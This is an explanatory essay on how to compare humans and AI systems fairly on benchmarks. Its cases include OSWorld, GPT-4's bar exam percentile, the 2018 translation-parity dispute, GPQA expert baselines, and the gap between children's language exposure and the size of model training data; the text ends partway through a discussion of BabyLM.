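# How to compare humans and AI systems fairly when they differ in prior knowledge and exposure

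## What a comparison between people and machines can show

Researchers usually find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by giving it a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score alone means little to most readers, so developers often compare it with the score of people who took the same test. A system that matches those people is called "human-level". Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, defend the practice in principle because most readers know roughly what people can do, which makes people a useful reference for judging what a system could automate or what risks it brings. But they argue that the label depends heavily on the choice of benchmark and of people. In their examples, models score 85–88% on a set of PhD-level science questions where experts average about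 70%, while the best AI agents in another evaluation reach only 50–70% of human performance.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026 produced a typical "human-level" headline. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a 75.0% success rate on the OSWorld-Verified benchmark, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". The benchmark consists of small tasks on a desktop computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. The model receives screenshots and sends mouse and keyboard actions. The press repeated the comparison, and heise online's *GPT-5.4* called 72.4% "the human reference value".

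Before concluding that a machine now uses a computer better than a person does, a reader would want to know which people and which model took the test, what each had seen before, how much time each had and what tools each could use.

The human participants were computer science students. According to *OSWorld* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, they had basic software skills but had never seen the tasks or used the software. This presumably refers to the less common programs, such as the image editor GIMP, since the benchmark also includes Chrome. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks. Their median time was 112 seconds, but a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI, a research group that inspected every task in the benchmark, expects that students spent much of their time on those tasks learning unfamiliar programs.

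XLANG, the University of Hong Kong laboratory behind the benchmark, attributed the success of the leading models of mid-2025 mainly to extensive "human trajectory data", or records of people working through computer tasks step by step. If that also holds for GPT-5.4, the headline comparison was between a practised system and people who were seeing some of the programs for the first time. The models and the people also worked differently. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands, and that in another 30% a short program can replace much of the clicking. A model that writes code fluently can fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with a script, which most people would not do.

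The test also changed between the two measurements. According to the *OSWorld* project page, the maintainers overhauled it in July 2025, after the human figure was measured, and they ask users to compare their results with the new ones. Epoch AI reports that the overhaul changed most of the task instructions and scoring rules, and that about 10% of the tasks still have serious errors. Some of the students' failures may therefore have come from broken tasks that have since been repaired. GPT-5.4's lead of 2.6 percentage points amounts to about nine of the 361 tasks, while about 36 tasks have serious errors, so the result is poor evidence that the model is "surpassing" people. It is still good evidence that the model can operate a desktop, and it is a large rise from the 47.3% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

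### What each side brings to the test

The 72.4% is a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test that the AI system takes. The OSWorld comparison does not quite meet this definition, because the test had changed slightly. A baseline is only as informative as the description of the group, and these students could represent first-time users of the software much better than they could represent office workers who use it daily.

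Prior knowledge is everything relevant that a person or system brings to the test, whether learned or built in. Exposure is the amount and kind of earlier experience with the test items, their format or their subject. The students had plenty of prior knowledge about computers but almost no exposure to some of the programs. A model may have been trained on a program, its manual and thousands of questions about it, and often nobody outside the company can say how much of this material the training included.

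Competence, what a person or system is able to do, differs from performance, what it shows under given test conditions. OpenAI's announcement, for example, lists an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, at 74.0% on OSWorld-Verified, with a note that the company had previously reported 64.7%. The higher score came with a new setting that preserves the original resolution of the screenshots. The model moved from well below the human score to just above it because it could see the screen better, and nothing in the note suggests that it had learned anything in between.

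### Firestone's case for species-fair comparison

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in the 1960s. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied it to AI by drawing on developmental psychology, a field that has long compared unlike minds. Babies drop their toys as if they expected nothing to fall, but this may only reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity. Psychologists therefore measured how long infants looked at objects that either rested on a surface or floated unsupported. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised, which showed that they had knowledge of gravity that their toy-dropping had not revealed.

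Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing does not depend on the vocal tract, this was stronger evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

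Firestone argues that machines deserve the same treatment. People and machines take in images differently, run at different speeds and give their answers in different forms. Any of these may lead them to behave differently, so a difference in behaviour does not by itself show a difference in what they know. A "species-fair" comparison removes these differences, or at least allows for them, before anyone draws a conclusion about competence.

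One of the paper's cases concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Researchers had generated patterns of visual noise that look meaningless to people but that classifiers confidently label as familiar objects. They label one pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", for example. A classifier of this kind has to pick from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot answer "black and white bars on a swirling background" or "looks like a crossword but isn't one". Many nonetheless took the labels as proof that the machines see nothing like people do. In 2019 Zhou and Firestone put people under the same restriction. They showed people the noise images with the machine's label and one or more random labels, such as "bagel" or "starfish", and asked them to choose. People picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

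The experiment shows that part of a difference many had attributed to vision came from the answers people were given to choose from. It does not establish that people and classifiers see the images alike, because agreement above chance is a modest result and choosing among a few labels is easier than choosing among the classifier's full list.

Test results can also misrepresent the abilities of language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. A false-belief test, for example, checks whether the test-taker understands that someone else can believe something untrue. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model, one that has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, taking such a test. The model may be unable to answer in the required format and still assign the higher probability to the correct continuation. Conversely, a model can pass a test through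 a shortcut without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

Firestone offers three ways to make a comparison fairer: give the machine the same limits as people, give people the same limits as the machine, or give each side a version of the task that suits it. The last is the most contentious. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an ongoing dispute over whether people and models should be tested under identical conditions or under conditions adapted to how each works. Identical conditions are easy to check but may put only one side at a disadvantage. Adapting the conditions removes that disadvantage but makes it easier for the experimenter to favour one side.

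There is an obvious worry here. If every failure can be blamed on the test, no machine ever fails. Firestone's reply is a case in which the excuses run out. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-classifying networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. Human limits could not explain the gap, because people did better. The answer options were the same two words for both, and the pictures favoured nobody in any evident way, since even ducklings and pigeons manage similar tasks. Some later test might still have turned up the ability in those networks, but the burden had shifted to whoever expected it. (These were image classifiers of the late 2010s, and the result does not carry over to current models.)

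### Three claims that people rest on one score

If the system still scores higher than the people after a comparison has dealt with all such obstacles, readers may draw any of three conclusions: that the system has the ability in question, that it learns as efficiently as people do, or that it can do the work that people do. Each conclusion requires a different kind of fairness, and a design that is fair for one can be unfair for another.

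| Claim | What the comparison must hold equal | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The system has the ability | Freedom from irrelevant obstacles, such as unclear instructions, an awkward answer format or a missing tool | How much each side practised beforehand |
| (b) It learns as efficiently as people | Prior experience, or else a measurement of it on both sides | The level each side finally reaches |
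| (c) It can do the work | The job and the standard for judging the result | Everything each side would have at work: training, tools, references |

Claim (a) is the one that Firestone's argument defends. For this claim, it does not matter how the system acquired its ability. A person who needed ten years to learn chess can play chess, and so can a program that needed a billion games. But the test must measure the ability named in the claim, and people often name a much broader one. The essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* quotes a group of AI scholars on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They hold that solving a benchmark of its problems does not establish expert mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability, among other things. However good AI systems become at mathematics,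 it would still be a mistake to infer the broader ability from the benchmark alone, because evidence for that ability has to come from tasks that require it.

Claim (b) depends on the learning history that claim (a) could ignore. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The shape-matching study compared efficiency by counting examples. On one of the problems, people needed six, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. A final score doesn't show how much learning it took. A model that answers 90% of a set of exam questions may have read a hundred times as much as a student who answers 80%. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews recent research on language and reasoning and concludes that language models often perform impressively but for the most part learn and generalise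 less efficiently than people on reasoning tasks.

Claim (c) reverses the standard again. An employer does not care whether a contractor learned the trade quickly or uses a reference book, so taking away the contractor's tools to make the comparison fair would spoil it.

Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports a test of this claim. Mercor, a company that hires experts to help train and test AI models, paid 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. The accountants averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. The AI model Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. The gap is too wide to be due to luck, and it supports Barton's conclusion, which he limits to well-defined tasks of medium length.

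It has two weaknesses as general evidence for claim (c). The tasks were simplified, and the accountants worked without AI, so any who use it at the office lacked one of their usual tools. Barton begins by noting that benchmark scores have soared, yet AI seems to have added little or nothing to productivity growth in US statistics. One possible reason is that many benchmarks support claim (a), but readers take them as support for (c). In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI against a broad range of human mental abilities, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) state that such tests cannot replace trials of a system in the setting where it will work.

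### One arithmetic test, three answers

In an invented example, an AI model with a calculator tool and a person with pencil and paper and a one-hour limit take a test of 100 multiplications of three-digit numbers. The model gets 99 right and the person gets 70. The headline would be that AI beats people at arithmetic by 29 points.

This comparison can't support claim (a), that the model can multiply, because the calculator did the multiplying. The model only read each problem and passed it on. The one-hour limit also held back the person, who knows how to multiply but ran out of time. Suppose that without the calculator and the time limit, the model scores 85 and the person 94. The person is now ahead, although neither has learned or forgotten anything since the first round. If both had a calculator, they might score 99 and 98, but the test would then measure little besides careful typing.

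Whether the calculator belongs to the model is disputed. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and a model without its tools may behave quite unlike the product people use. They concede that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. Their minimum requirement is that people in the human baseline get the same tools as the AI system. That removes the unfairness, but a test on which both sides use calculators still does not measure the ability to multiply. For claim (a), the tool that does the tested work must be removed, unless the claim is explicitly about the model and its tool together.

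None of these scores bears on claim (b). The person may have worked through two thousand multiplications at school, and the model's training data contained an unknown number, possibly millions. To compare learning, an experimenter could invent an operation that is new to both, give worked examples one at a time and count how many each needs before getting nine out of ten new problems right. If the person needs six and the model sixty, the person learned from a tenth of the examples, even if the model scored higher on every earlier test.

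Claim (c) depends on the job, so suppose a firm wants someone to check invoices. In a fair trial, the clerk who does this now can use the usual calculator, spreadsheet and last year's invoices, and the model can use its tools too. Both then get nearly every product right, so multiplication no longer separates them. They may still differ in how well they catch wrong quantities, which multiplication doesn't reveal. If ten invoices out of a hundred state the wrong quantity, and the clerk catches eight in three hours while the model catches five in two minutes, the firm has to weigh three more missed errors against three hours of the clerk's wages, and the original 29 points don't help with that decision.

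### Should people and machines compete at all?

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that contests between people and AI, however fair, are the wrong target. They want the field to spend less effort on testing whether an AI can do a task instead of a person and more on measuring how much better a person does with an AI's help. Their main reason is that benchmarks steer development. If benchmarks reward beating a person working alone, developers will build substitutes for people, which could harm wages and employment, and will neglect qualities that matter only to a partner, such as asking clarifying questions or admitting uncertainty. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which the AI that was most accurate alone was not the best teammate, because people found it hard to predict. They add that testing the AI alone would greatly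 underestimate the danger of misuse, where the threat is a person using an AI.

The paper reports mixed evidence on teams. In one study, people and AI together appraised medical evidence with 89–96% accuracy, better than either alone. Another found that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust. Team studies are slow and expensive, and their results depend on how skilled the participants are at working with AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept these drawbacks and propose reserving full team trials for systems close to deployment and using cheap solo benchmarks for basic screening.

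The objection affects only claim (c) of the three. Whether a model can multiply, or how many examples it needs to learn something new, does not depend on who works alongside it. But people increasingly do "the work that people do" with AI, and for such jobs, comparing a model alone with an unaided person describes a situation that rarely occurs. The model's solo result still matters for work that a system will do unattended. Kulveit and colleagues make this point about driverless cars, and they describe standalone tests as the answer to a different question.

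Their proposed first study also shows that evaluating a team requires a fair comparison between the person and the AI working alone. Programmers would fix real faults in open-source software under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working together live, and the two taking turns. Suppose the person alone fixes 50 faults out of 100, the AI alone 70 and the live team 72. The team fixes 22 more faults than the person but only two more than the AI. If the AI's solo run had suffered from a bad setting like the one that blurred GPT-5.3-Codex's screenshots, even that gain of two might be an artefact.

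## Choosing which people to compare with

Whether a model's test score counts as "human-level" depends on which people it is compared with. The reference group is the population that the people in a human baseline represent. In the OSWorld baseline, for example, the students represented first-time users of the software.

Researchers usually pick from four kinds of people: crowdworkers hired online for small paid tasks, a representative sample of some general population, professionals who do the work for a living, or the best expert they can find. Crowdworkers are cheap and quick to recruit, which explains much of their popularity. Experts are slow and expensive to recruit, and there may be only a few of them. The same model generally looks worse when compared with a more skilled group.

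### GPT-4's bar exam score against four groups

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. Law graduates in the United States take the bar exam to get a licence to practise. GPT-4 took the Uniform Bar Exam, which is half multiple choice and half essays, and scored 298 out of 400.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the source of GPT-4's "top 10%" bar exam result. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report cites no source for the figure. The figure matches a chart from Illinois, which used to publish percentiles for its own, similar exam. The February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and repeaters score much lower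 than people on their first attempt. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 test takers were repeating the exam.

The same 298 points give these percentiles in Martínez's analysis:

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
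| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from the Illinois charts. The last two are estimates, because nobody publishes the scores of those groups separately. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), took their average of 287.6 from official data and worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York. This puts GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile and the most common passing score, 270, at the 31st. To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, one removes the bottom 31%. Of the remaining 69%, GPT-4 beats 62 − 31 = 31, and 31/69 is 45%. (The paper's abstract gives about the 48th percentile, which is the figure its own table lists for a score of 300.)

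The essay column is the least reliable. Trained lawyers graded GPT-4's essays, but they reported no training in marking bar exams and no use of a marking guide. They compared the essays with sample answers from Maryland whose own marks are unclear. The multiple-choice score is more reliable, since Martínez reproduced it almost exactly, but it depends on the prompt. GPT-4 scored at the 64th percentile of first-timers when it was simply asked to answer the question, and at the 87th when the prompt included worked examples.

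Which row to use depends on the claim. The claim that GPT-4 would pass needs no reference group, because 298 is above 270. First-timers are the right group for the claim that GPT-4 does better than most people who try the exam. The last row is the right one for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, although it compares exam results rather than legal work. The February group is the right choice for few claims, if any.

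### The 2018 dispute over human parity in translation

In March 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English at the level of professional translators. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined "human parity" as no statistically significant difference between the scores that human judges give to the machine's translations and to people's. The judges were bilingual crowdworkers who saw one sentence and one translation at a time and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The best version of the system averaged 69.0, and a set of human translations that Microsoft had commissioned averaged 68.5.

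This comparison involved two groups of people, the translators and the judges, and the choice of each mattered.

The evaluation also included an older human translation of the same test, which the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual competition, had released as its official reference. It averaged only 62.1, significantly below the system, so the system equalled one human translation and clearly beat another. Hassan and colleagues knew that the older translation contained errors and used the better one as the standard, which was the stricter choice. They had also noticed that crowdworkers hired to translate often use online machine translation, so comparing a system with their work partly means comparing it with another machine.

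The judges became the main point of dispute. Two teams re-examined the claim within months, using data that Microsoft had made public. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, hired professional translators and asked them which of two translations better expressed the meaning of the Chinese text. Leaving ties aside, the translators chose the human version of single sentences 86 times out of 189, which is not a significant preference. On whole articles they chose it 104 times out of 178, which is significant. Some errors only show up across sentences. In one six-sentence article about an app, the machine translation used three different names for it, each of which might look acceptable by itself.

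Professional judges alone were therefore not enough to overturn the parity result. They also had to see the whole document.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, tested the effect of expertise more directly. Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology ranked the same translations, and everyone could see the neighbouring sentences. The professionals ranked the human translation significantly above Microsoft's. For the researchers, the difference was smaller and not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more often, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Both values are low, and with so few judges, the habits of one or two people could explain part of the result.

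The same team found a fault in the test. Half of the "Chinese" sentences were English sentences that a person had translated for the competition. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which makes it easier to translate again. On these sentences, the machine scored slightly higher than the human translation, though not significantly. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored clearly higher.

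Together, the two studies support the claim that bilingual crowdworkers who read isolated sentences could not tell the system's quality from that of a good human translation. This is narrower than the claim Microsoft announced, but it was still a remarkable result for 2018.

The field has since adopted the stricter design. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) describes an evaluation with professional annotators and whole documents. Machine translation has also improved a great deal. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines WMT evaluations in which annotators mark every error in a translation. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year it came second from Japanese to Chinese and eighth from English to Spanish, while two human translations from English to German came sixth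 and ninth.

These rankings show that the best systems now beat the kind of human translation that researchers had used as the standard for decades. That doesn't mean machines beat the best translators, because each human translation is one commissioned version, and the quality varies. Annotators found errors in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair and year.

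A more careful parity claim names its reference group. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) reports that some now claim "layman human parity" for widely used languages. The benchmark contains 3,456 inputs that are hard for leading models. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". Three leading systems translated it into Czech with a word for female nurses, but a human translator did not. Contributors chose such inputs because models fail on them, so the benchmark shows what kinds of mistakes remain but not how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

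### Experts outside their specialty

"Expert" is also an ambiguous reference group, because an expert in one subject is a layperson in most others. Rein and colleagues created GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave each question to people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field, and to highly skilled people from other fields. The first group got 65% right. The second got 34%, even though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

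A claim that a model beats "PhD-level experts" on these questions could refer to either figure. The higher figure is also not any one person's score, because it combines biologists' answers to biology questions with physicists' answers to physics questions. Suppose the test has equal numbers of questions from the three fields, and each scientist gets 65% in their own field and 34% in the other two. Each scientist's total is (65 + 34 + 34)/3, or about 44%. A model that scored 60% in every field would beat each scientist on the whole test but lose to each one in their own field.

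Both comparisons are legitimate. A laboratory that can call a specialist in each field should compare the model with the 65%. Someone who wants to know whether the model has a wider command of science than any one scientist should use the 44%. For the strongest models, the choice no longer changes the conclusion on GPQA, because Romero and colleagues report that they score well above specialists too. The choice still matters on harder tests. It also matters within fields, since an expert on contract law may be a poor stand-in for a tax lawyer.

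### A representative sample of educated adults

Specialists are the wrong group for a claim about general intelligence, since they represent the top of one narrow range. For Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high school diploma, to capture the full range of human ability. They exclude children and less educated adults because they want to predict how a system will cope with real situations, which require knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling.

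The human sample and the AI system would take the same tests under the same conditions. The tests cover ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. For each faculty, the researchers would report what percentage of the sample the system outperforms, giving a profile of ten percentiles instead of a single grade.

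Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the median person on at least one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten can match "at least 50% of the human sample". A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

The description of the second profile is true of each faculty separately, but it is easy to misread because few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be (one half to the tenth power). But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be one in eleven. So a system just above the median on all ten would have an unusually even profile for a person,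 and most people would still beat it on at least one faculty.

The proposal uses a reference group that readers can picture, but it works less well for specialised knowledge. Most adults would have to guess at GPQA's chemistry questions, so a model could outperform nearly all of them and still be useless to a chemist.

### Scales for the whole world population

Romero and colleagues want to go further and use everyone alive as the reference group. They rate test questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and tie the levels of each scale to the share of the world's population that would answer correctly:

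L = −log_B(p)

Here L is the level of difficulty, p is the share of people who would succeed, and B is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. If B = 10, a question that 1% of people would get right is at level 2, because L = −log₁₀(0.01) = 2. A question that 10% would get right is at level 1, and one that 0.1% would get right is at level 3.

A logarithmic scale shows differences between rare skills more clearly than percentiles do. A skill that one person in 100 has is at the 99th percentile, and a skill that one in 10,000 has is at the 99.99th. These percentiles look almost the same, but on the logarithmic scale with B = 10, the skills are two levels apart, at 2 and 4. This makes the scale useful for systems that are already far above the typical person.

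Finding p is difficult because nobody has given these tests to a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues start from tests that particular groups have taken and ask a large language model to estimate how everyone else would do. One example is a question about walking speed from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. In the PISA sample, 19% answered it correctly. The researchers give the model the question, this figure and a description of the students, and ask it to estimate the worldwide percentage, allowing for factors such as age, access to schooling, health and how much adults forget after they leave school.

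To validate the method, the researchers used cases where they knew the answer. They gave a model the success rate of one subgroup, such as the participants from one country, and asked it for the success rate of the whole sample. They tried five models on three sets of questions. For two of the sets, they also report what happens if one simply uses the subgroup's rate unchanged:

| Test | Method | Average error (percentage points) | Correlation with the true rates |
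|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles | Language models | 3.0–4.3 | 0.92–0.98 |
| ICAR | Subgroup's rate, unchanged | 6.8 | 0.95 |
| PISA | Language models | 8.7–11.2 | 0.76–0.83 |
| TIMSS, school mathematics and science in many countries | Language models | 12.1–16.4 | 0.53–0.71 |
| TIMSS | Subgroup's rate, unchanged | 12.9 | 0.83 |

The models reduced the error on the puzzles, but most of them increased it on TIMSS, where all of them did worse than the unchanged rates at ordering questions by difficulty. Their estimates also fitted some countries much better than others. The correlation was about 0.59 in a cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in one that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland and Egypt, where the estimates gave almost no information about which questions were harder. Romero and colleagues attribute this difference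 to the cultural bias of the language models. The method is meant to represent the whole world, so working best for English-speaking countries is a serious problem.

Even the good result on the puzzles covers only the easier part of the task. In the validation, the model estimated the total for a sample that included the subgroup. In actual use, it has to extrapolate from 15-year-olds at school to adults of every age, including people who never went to school, and no data exist to check the answer.

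The scales also need adjusting before anyone can compare levels across abilities. When Romero and colleagues estimated B separately for each ability, it was about 32 for volume, a scale based on how long a task takes, and only 1.6 for comprehension. So one more level would make success about 32 times rarer on the volume scale but less than twice as rare on the comprehension scale. These estimates also depend on the language models' extrapolations.

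Readers may also not have the whole world's population in mind when they hear "human-level". That population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the standard easier to reach than one based on healthy, educated adults. For now, their scales may help to sort questions roughly by difficulty, but the extrapolation is too uncertain to settle a close comparison between a model and people.

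### Mean, median, percentile or best attempt

After choosing a group, researchers must also decide how to summarise its scores. Suppose ten people take a test and score 20, 62, 66, 68, 70, 72, 74, 76, 80 and 92, while a model scores 69. The people's mean is 68, so the model is above average. Their median, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth scores, is 71, so the model is below the typical person. It outperforms four of the ten people and is 23 points behind the best.

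The mean and the median differ because of the person who scored 20. If that person gave up halfway or misunderstood the instructions, the median is the better summary, because one very low score barely affects it. If people who score that low are a normal part of the workforce the model might replace, the mean is better, because it reflects how much work the whole group would get right.

A percentile shows where the model's score falls among human scores, but estimating high percentiles requires many people. A sample of ten is too small to locate the 99th percentile, and even its average varies by chance.

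Some researchers compare the model with the best human attempt, as Jaffe and Sherburn do in *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well models choose research experiments. This comparison suits a claim that a system exceeds the best that people can do. But the best attempt depends on how many people tried. If skill is normally distributed, the expected best of two people is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the expected best of three is 0.85, and the expected best of ten is 1.54.

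The higher of two people's scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. If scores are measured in standard deviations from the mean, the expected average is zero. The expected gap between two independent normal scores is 2/√π, or about 1.13, so the expected higher score is half of that, or about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. For n people, the expected best score is the integral of x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ over all values of x, where φ(x) is the density of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of people below x. The factors n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ give the probability density for one of the n people scoring x and the other n − 1 scoring lower.

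If the mean on a test is 60 and the standard deviation is 10, the expected best score is 65.6 with two people, 68.5 with three and 75.4 with ten. A model that scores 70 would beat the typical best of three people and lose to the typical best of ten, even though the ten are no more skilled on average. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample maximum partly because the uncertainty of a maximum is difficult to quantify.

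The effect can be even stronger when researchers take the best attempt on each task. If two programmers each solve 60% of a set of tasks and their failures are unrelated, both fail on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the tasks, so at least one of them succeeds on 84%. A model that solves 75% would beat each programmer but lose to the "best human attempt", a score that neither programmer reached alone. This comparison may suit a company that can put two people on every task and recognise the better result, but not one that employs a single programmer.

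Developers can easily disclose such choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, says developers should state how many people took part in a human baseline. If they summarise the people's scores with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model, they should also briefly explain why. Knowing the number of participants, a reader can at least tell whether a "best human" score came from three people or from thirty.

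## Comparing models with children

Burnell and colleagues leave children out of their human sample. Researchers who want to know how a system learns have good reason to compare it with children, who are still learning. But the claim that a model "performs like a seven-year-old" compares two learners with very different histories. An adult expert and a model may have read the same textbooks. A seven-year-old has read very little and has heard a tiny fraction of the words in a model's training data, but has spent seven years looking at things, handling them and talking to people.

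### Words heard and tokens read

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that an average child hears about 561,000 words a month. The estimate uses an average of 1,537 words an hour from transcripts of 42 children and assumes 12 waking hours a day. At that rate, a child would hear about 47 million words (84 months × 561,000) by their seventh birthday. Frank's check that the rate stays constant covered only ages 8 to 36 months, so the seven-year total is an extrapolation.

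Many companies keep the size of their training data secret, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) reports that it trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. The training data contained about 700,000 tokens for each of the 47 million words the child has heard. Counting words on both sides would lower the ratio. In the transcripts that Frank used to train models, 24 million words became about 47 million tokens. If DeepSeek's text splits the same way, it trained the model on about 17 trillion words, or 360,000 for each word the child has heard.

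Other estimates of children's input vary widely. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, gives rough bounds of 100,000 and one million words a month. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) uses a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, which includes speech that the child merely overhears. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses 13,000 words a day. The last two both rely on a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues, so they don't confirm each other. Extending each rate to age seven gives:

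| Estimate | Words heard by age seven | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's tokens per word heard |
|---|---|---|
| Frank, 2023, lower bound | 8.4 million | 3.9 million |
| *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* | 14–49 million | 0.7–2.4 million |
| *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* | 33 million | 1 million |
| Frank, 2026 | 47 million | 700,000 |
| Frank, 2023, upper bound | 84 million | 390,000 |

The estimates for children differ by a factor of ten, but that hardly matters when DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned from several hundred thousand times as much text as a child hears in words. The gap has also grown. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, learned from about 500 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned from 66 times as many.

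### Training a model on a child's share of words

One way to remove the gap is to train models on about as many words as a child hears. Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. At Frank's rate of 561,000 words a month, a child hears 10 million words by about 18 months and 100 million by about age 15. The 2026 edition keeps both limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

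The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes an item if it assigns the higher probability to the correct sentence, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the winners from 2023 to 2025. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, still has the best scores, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. The human baseline is about 90%.

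Those humans were 20 paid evaluators who each judged 335 pairs. Bazin and colleagues defend using adult scores by arguing that children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. But a five-year-old might still do badly on hundreds of written pairs, some with unfamiliar words. The 10-million-word model has no human counterpart, because an 18-month-old can't take this test. A score of 81% from so few words is impressive, and it shows that a model doesn't need trillions of words to learn most basic grammar.

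The models do worse on the constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn from examples. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. Moving the first one instead gives "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children aged three to five make many mistakes with such questions, but very rarely that one. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) describes models trained on 8.5 million words from conversations with children, near the low end of what American children hear by age three. These models preferred questions formed by a rule based on word order. A later test of several such constructions gave a similar result. According to Bazin and colleagues, a GPT-2-type model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, and increasing the training data to as much as 50 million words did not help it form questions.

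BabyLM brings the amount of text down to roughly what a child hears, but several other differences remain:

- **Repetition.** *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules allow ten passes over the data and set no limit on computing power. Ten passes over 100 million words make a billion, which would take a child almost 150 years to hear. The organisers of the early editions, which had no limit on passes, argued that people also return to their memories of language. Bazin and colleagues object that this assumes a good deal about how children learn, without evidence.
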